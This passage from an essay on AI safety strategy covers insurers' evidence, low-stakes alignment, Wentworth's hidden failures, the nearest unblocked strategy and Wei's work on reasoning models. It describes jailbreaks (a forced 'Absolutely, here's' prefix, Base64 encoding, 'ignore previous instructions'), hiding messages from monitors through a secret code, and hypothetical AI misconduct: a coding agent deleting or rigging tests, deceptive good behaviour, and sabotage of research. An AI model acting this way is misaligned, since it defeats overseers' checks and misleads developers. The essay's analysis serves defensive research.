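These are theoretical judgements about very capable future systems, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. It follows more generally that a developer with three similar filters may gain more from a mediocre defence that fails in different places than from a fourth good filter.

### Would an insurer accept the evidence?

A model's failure rate may be low enough without anyone being able to show it, because a test that finds no failures rules out only fairly high rates, and a new attack can make the result obsolete. Insurers are a useful check on the premise that we can know the failure rate, because they lose money if they get it wrong.

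So far most insurers are avoiding the risk. According to CSIS, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026. In a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, answers relied on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Insurers often can't tell which models a customer uses, or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist.

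Some of the largest claims concern copyright, so this is only partly a judgment about robustness. CSIS also attributes several very different losses to the same failure, including Air Canada's C$812 loss over a chatbot's mistake and the fraud against Arup. The Arup fraud worked by deceiving people, so it isn't evidence that a language model was unreliable.

Some insurers do cover AI. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and other specialists offer policies with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million. Mortgage screening is a defined task with a record of results that an insurer can inspect. The premise is plausible for jobs like this, but much weaker for a general assistant that reads whatever strangers send it.

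In *low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a setting in which developers need less advance knowledge. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a long period. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the situations it encounters. When those situations change, the system performs badly for a while and then adapts, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

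Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that had the right aims throughout, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so making 100 times as many decisions cuts it to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simpler training problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano thinks experiments so far fit the theory. The argument also assumes someone can judge how good each decision was.

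The product ρk is the useful part for a company deciding where to use an agent, because it puts an upper limit on the damage before a repair. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour and the company needs a day to notice and fix a problem. If each decision is a refund of at most £20, the company can lose up to £480,000 in that day. If each is a payment of at most £10,000, it can lose up to £240 million. The company can calculate both figures without testing the model, but they assume that the company notices the problem within a day.

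### Failures that nobody sees

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) explains how that assumption can fail. Most engineers build something, see what goes wrong, and improve it. Wentworth thinks this process would probably make advanced AI safe if it worked, so he worries about situations where it doesn't. Two are well known among alignment researchers: a system might become dangerously capable so quickly that developers get no second attempt, or it might behave well on purpose until it no longer has to. Wentworth concentrates on simpler possibilities.

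The repair process can hide problems. If a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they could do it by stopping their software from reporting errors. The dashboard would improve, but customers would have the same trouble as before. Wentworth argues that training on human ratings has the same flaw, because it fixes some mistakes but also rewards those that raters overlook.

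Training can reward errors that merely look right, even when the model has no goals of its own. Whether it does depends on the quality of the check. When a program checks the answer to a sum, training can't reward a plausible wrong answer, but if a busy person rates a legal memo and misses an invented court case, training makes similar inventions more likely.

A second possibility is that nobody knows what to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works as requested, but nobody asked whether people could turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the engine would not have revealed the slow harm to people's health. Tests of whether an assistant completes its tasks could also miss effects that take years to appear.

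Wentworth also quotes Christiano on goals that are hard to measure. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to observe, but it can't so easily teach a system to help Bob work out whether he should. This problem affects advice far more than arithmetic or prompt injection, where people can usually agree afterwards on whether the system failed.

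Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that until recently, people lacked the power to cause extinction easily. That may be a good reason to worry about far more capable systems, but it supports using mitigations for most current products. Companies with badly designed incentives usually discover their mistakes after a disaster, and most such disasters are survivable.

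Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and reversal can't substitute for prevention when an action is irreversible. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the proof assumes that a review cannot stop the action in time. A company can sometimes make that assumption false by delaying the action. If it holds an agent's payments for a day before releasing them, a clerk can cancel those made by a hijacked agent before they become permanent. Holding an email also works, but a leak can't be undone once someone has read the document.

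### When a patch invites the next failure

Even when people notice a failure and repair it, a very similar one may take its place. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests. The agent deletes the tests that fail, so they add a penalty for deleting tests. It then edits the tests so that they always pass. When the developers forbid that too, it writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Each patch blocks one way of cheating but leaves in place the reward that makes cheating worthwhile.

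The argument applies only if something is searching for ways to reach a goal, there are too many possible methods for developers to list, and developers cannot define the goal completely. For example, a programmer cannot check every way of making a faulty program pass its tests, whereas in noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre leaves only eight squares to check.

Corrections can make steady progress on ordinary errors such as miscounting. A model doesn't miscount to achieve some aim, so correcting it doesn't push it towards another kind of miscount. The correction may not carry over to longer lists, but that is a separate problem.

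Prompt attacks meet the conditions even if the model has no goals, because the attacker does the searching. If a filter blocks "ignore previous instructions", the attacker looks for the closest wording that the filter allows. Reinforcement learning can also do the searching during training, when it rewards whichever behaviour scores well and developers must then discover what that behaviour is. The most serious case is a capable model that searches while it runs, because it might also look for ways to keep its developers from noticing, and patches made only after a visible failure would not deal with that.

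Some researchers reply that nobody sensible would build a system to pursue a simple target subject to a growing list of exceptions. This is a good reason to avoid such designs, but an attacker can exploit a system that wasn't designed this way. A better reply for prompt attacks is that each repair may make the next working attack harder to find. If every repair doubles the effort needed, ten repairs raise it about a thousandfold, and most criminals will look for easier victims, but the effort hardly rises if a small change of wording gets around each repair. Developers can tell which is happening by recording how much effort their own testers need to find a working attack after each repair.

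### The case against waiting for principles

Some alignment researchers defend deliberately combining partial methods. They argue that others too often abandon an approach because of a theoretical objection that falls short of an impossibility proof. Even a proof may rule out only a method that works in every case. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, and most theorists think none exists, but fast methods exist for some restricted sets. Similarly, a proof that no filter works for every conceivable model leaves open whether one works well enough for a particular model. Researchers find this out by trying, and the attempt often gives them ideas for new methods.

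In a 2025 essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to trust work that people can test. He observes that people have a good record of judging research when experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof can settle a dispute, and a much worse one in subjects like philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue. People can check a parameterised query or a proof in Lean, but even a principled-sounding theory of why a future system will be safe may be something they can only argue about.

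Carlsmith expects that making superhuman AI safe will require ideas that nobody can test immediately, in addition to empirical work. He suggests automating the testable research first, then using it to develop better ways of judging the rest. This could fail if the AIs doing the research deliberately sabotage it, or if developers leave too little time for it.

The best-known historical argument against hand-built principles is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps for a while, but eventually a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. In chess, deep search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years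 later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown presents Stephen McAleer's similar view about safety, that alignment methods must improve as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning. Adversarial training is one candidate, since developers can use extra computing power to find more attacks. Brown disagrees with parts of McAleer's case.

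The history of reasoning errors fits Sutton's lesson well. Models became much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning, without anyone programming in the rules of good reasoning. But the lesson is a much weaker argument against guarantees. The chess programs that relied on deep search also needed the exact rules of chess, which people had written by hand. Lean had the same role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In both cases, a general method searched for the answer, and fixed rules determined what counted as success.

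In Sutton's examples, success also depends on average performance. A chess program can lose one game in a thousand and still be the best in the world, but an agent that resists 999 attacks may leak a company's customer records on the thousandth.

### Redesign, and what to do with the time

If repeated repairs bring less and less improvement, developers can change the system instead. Wei (2024) recommends this in *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk about the move to reasoning models at OpenAI. Earlier models had to start answering at once, which attackers could exploit. One attack told the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely, here's", after which the most natural continuation was to comply. Another put the request into Base64, a way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. An early version of Claude could read Base64, but its safety training had apparently not covered such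 requests.

Wei proposed to remedy both by giving the model time to think, so that it could decode the request and consider whether answering would be harmful before replying. On a set of known jailbreaks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted far more attacks than GPT-4o, though not all of them. Wei notes that extra thought doesn't help when the safety policy is unclear, for instance on how much to explain about what people did in the past.

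Reasoning removed one cause of failure but did not make robustness come "almost for free", as Wei hoped a better design might. Two years later, an improved attacker could still hijack a leading reasoning model without extra filters in most attempts. Another of Wei's examples supports the advice better. A customer who can retrain a model can teach it a secret code and then exchange harmful messages that the provider's monitors can't read. If customers can only send prompts, they can't change the model's weights to teach it the code. CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions before reading untrusted text, is a redesign of the same kind.

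The expected-harm formula can help a developer decide when to stop relying on patches. If a product's use doubles every year and the developer halves its failure rate every year, total harm stays level. Once the failure rate falls more slowly, harm rises even though each new model fails less often than the last. The developer then needs a different design or tighter permissions.

Many researchers hold a middle view, in which mitigations limit the damage while researchers look for principled solutions. In a 2025 talk, published as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described when this is likely to work. In a world he calls Basinland, alignment is difficult but nothing is working against the developers. Partial solutions add up, and a roughly right system can help with the remaining improvements. In Adversaria, capable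 systems exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant. One weak point can be fatal there, and partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence. Irving says nobody knows which world we are in.

The talk is about superhuman systems, but the distinction also fits current failures. Brittleness and arithmetic errors belong in Basinland, where a method that removes half of the errors is half as good as one that removes them all. Prompt attacks belong in Adversaria by definition, although the opponent is a person. Irving still counts methods that work only up to a known breaking point as useful, which suggests that a company needs to know where a mitigation fails before relying on it, so that it can plan around the failure. For example, a company that knows its filter fails against attackers who can make hundreds of attempts can block accounts after ten.

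The time that mitigations provide is useful only if someone uses it to develop better solutions, and successful mitigations can weaken the incentive to do so. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid safety methods that make their systems less capable, for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects should pursue these methods. A company whose filters stop nearly all known attacks has a similar reason to postpone a secure design that completes fewer tasks. Website owners were slow to adopt even parameterised queries, which had far smaller drawbacks.
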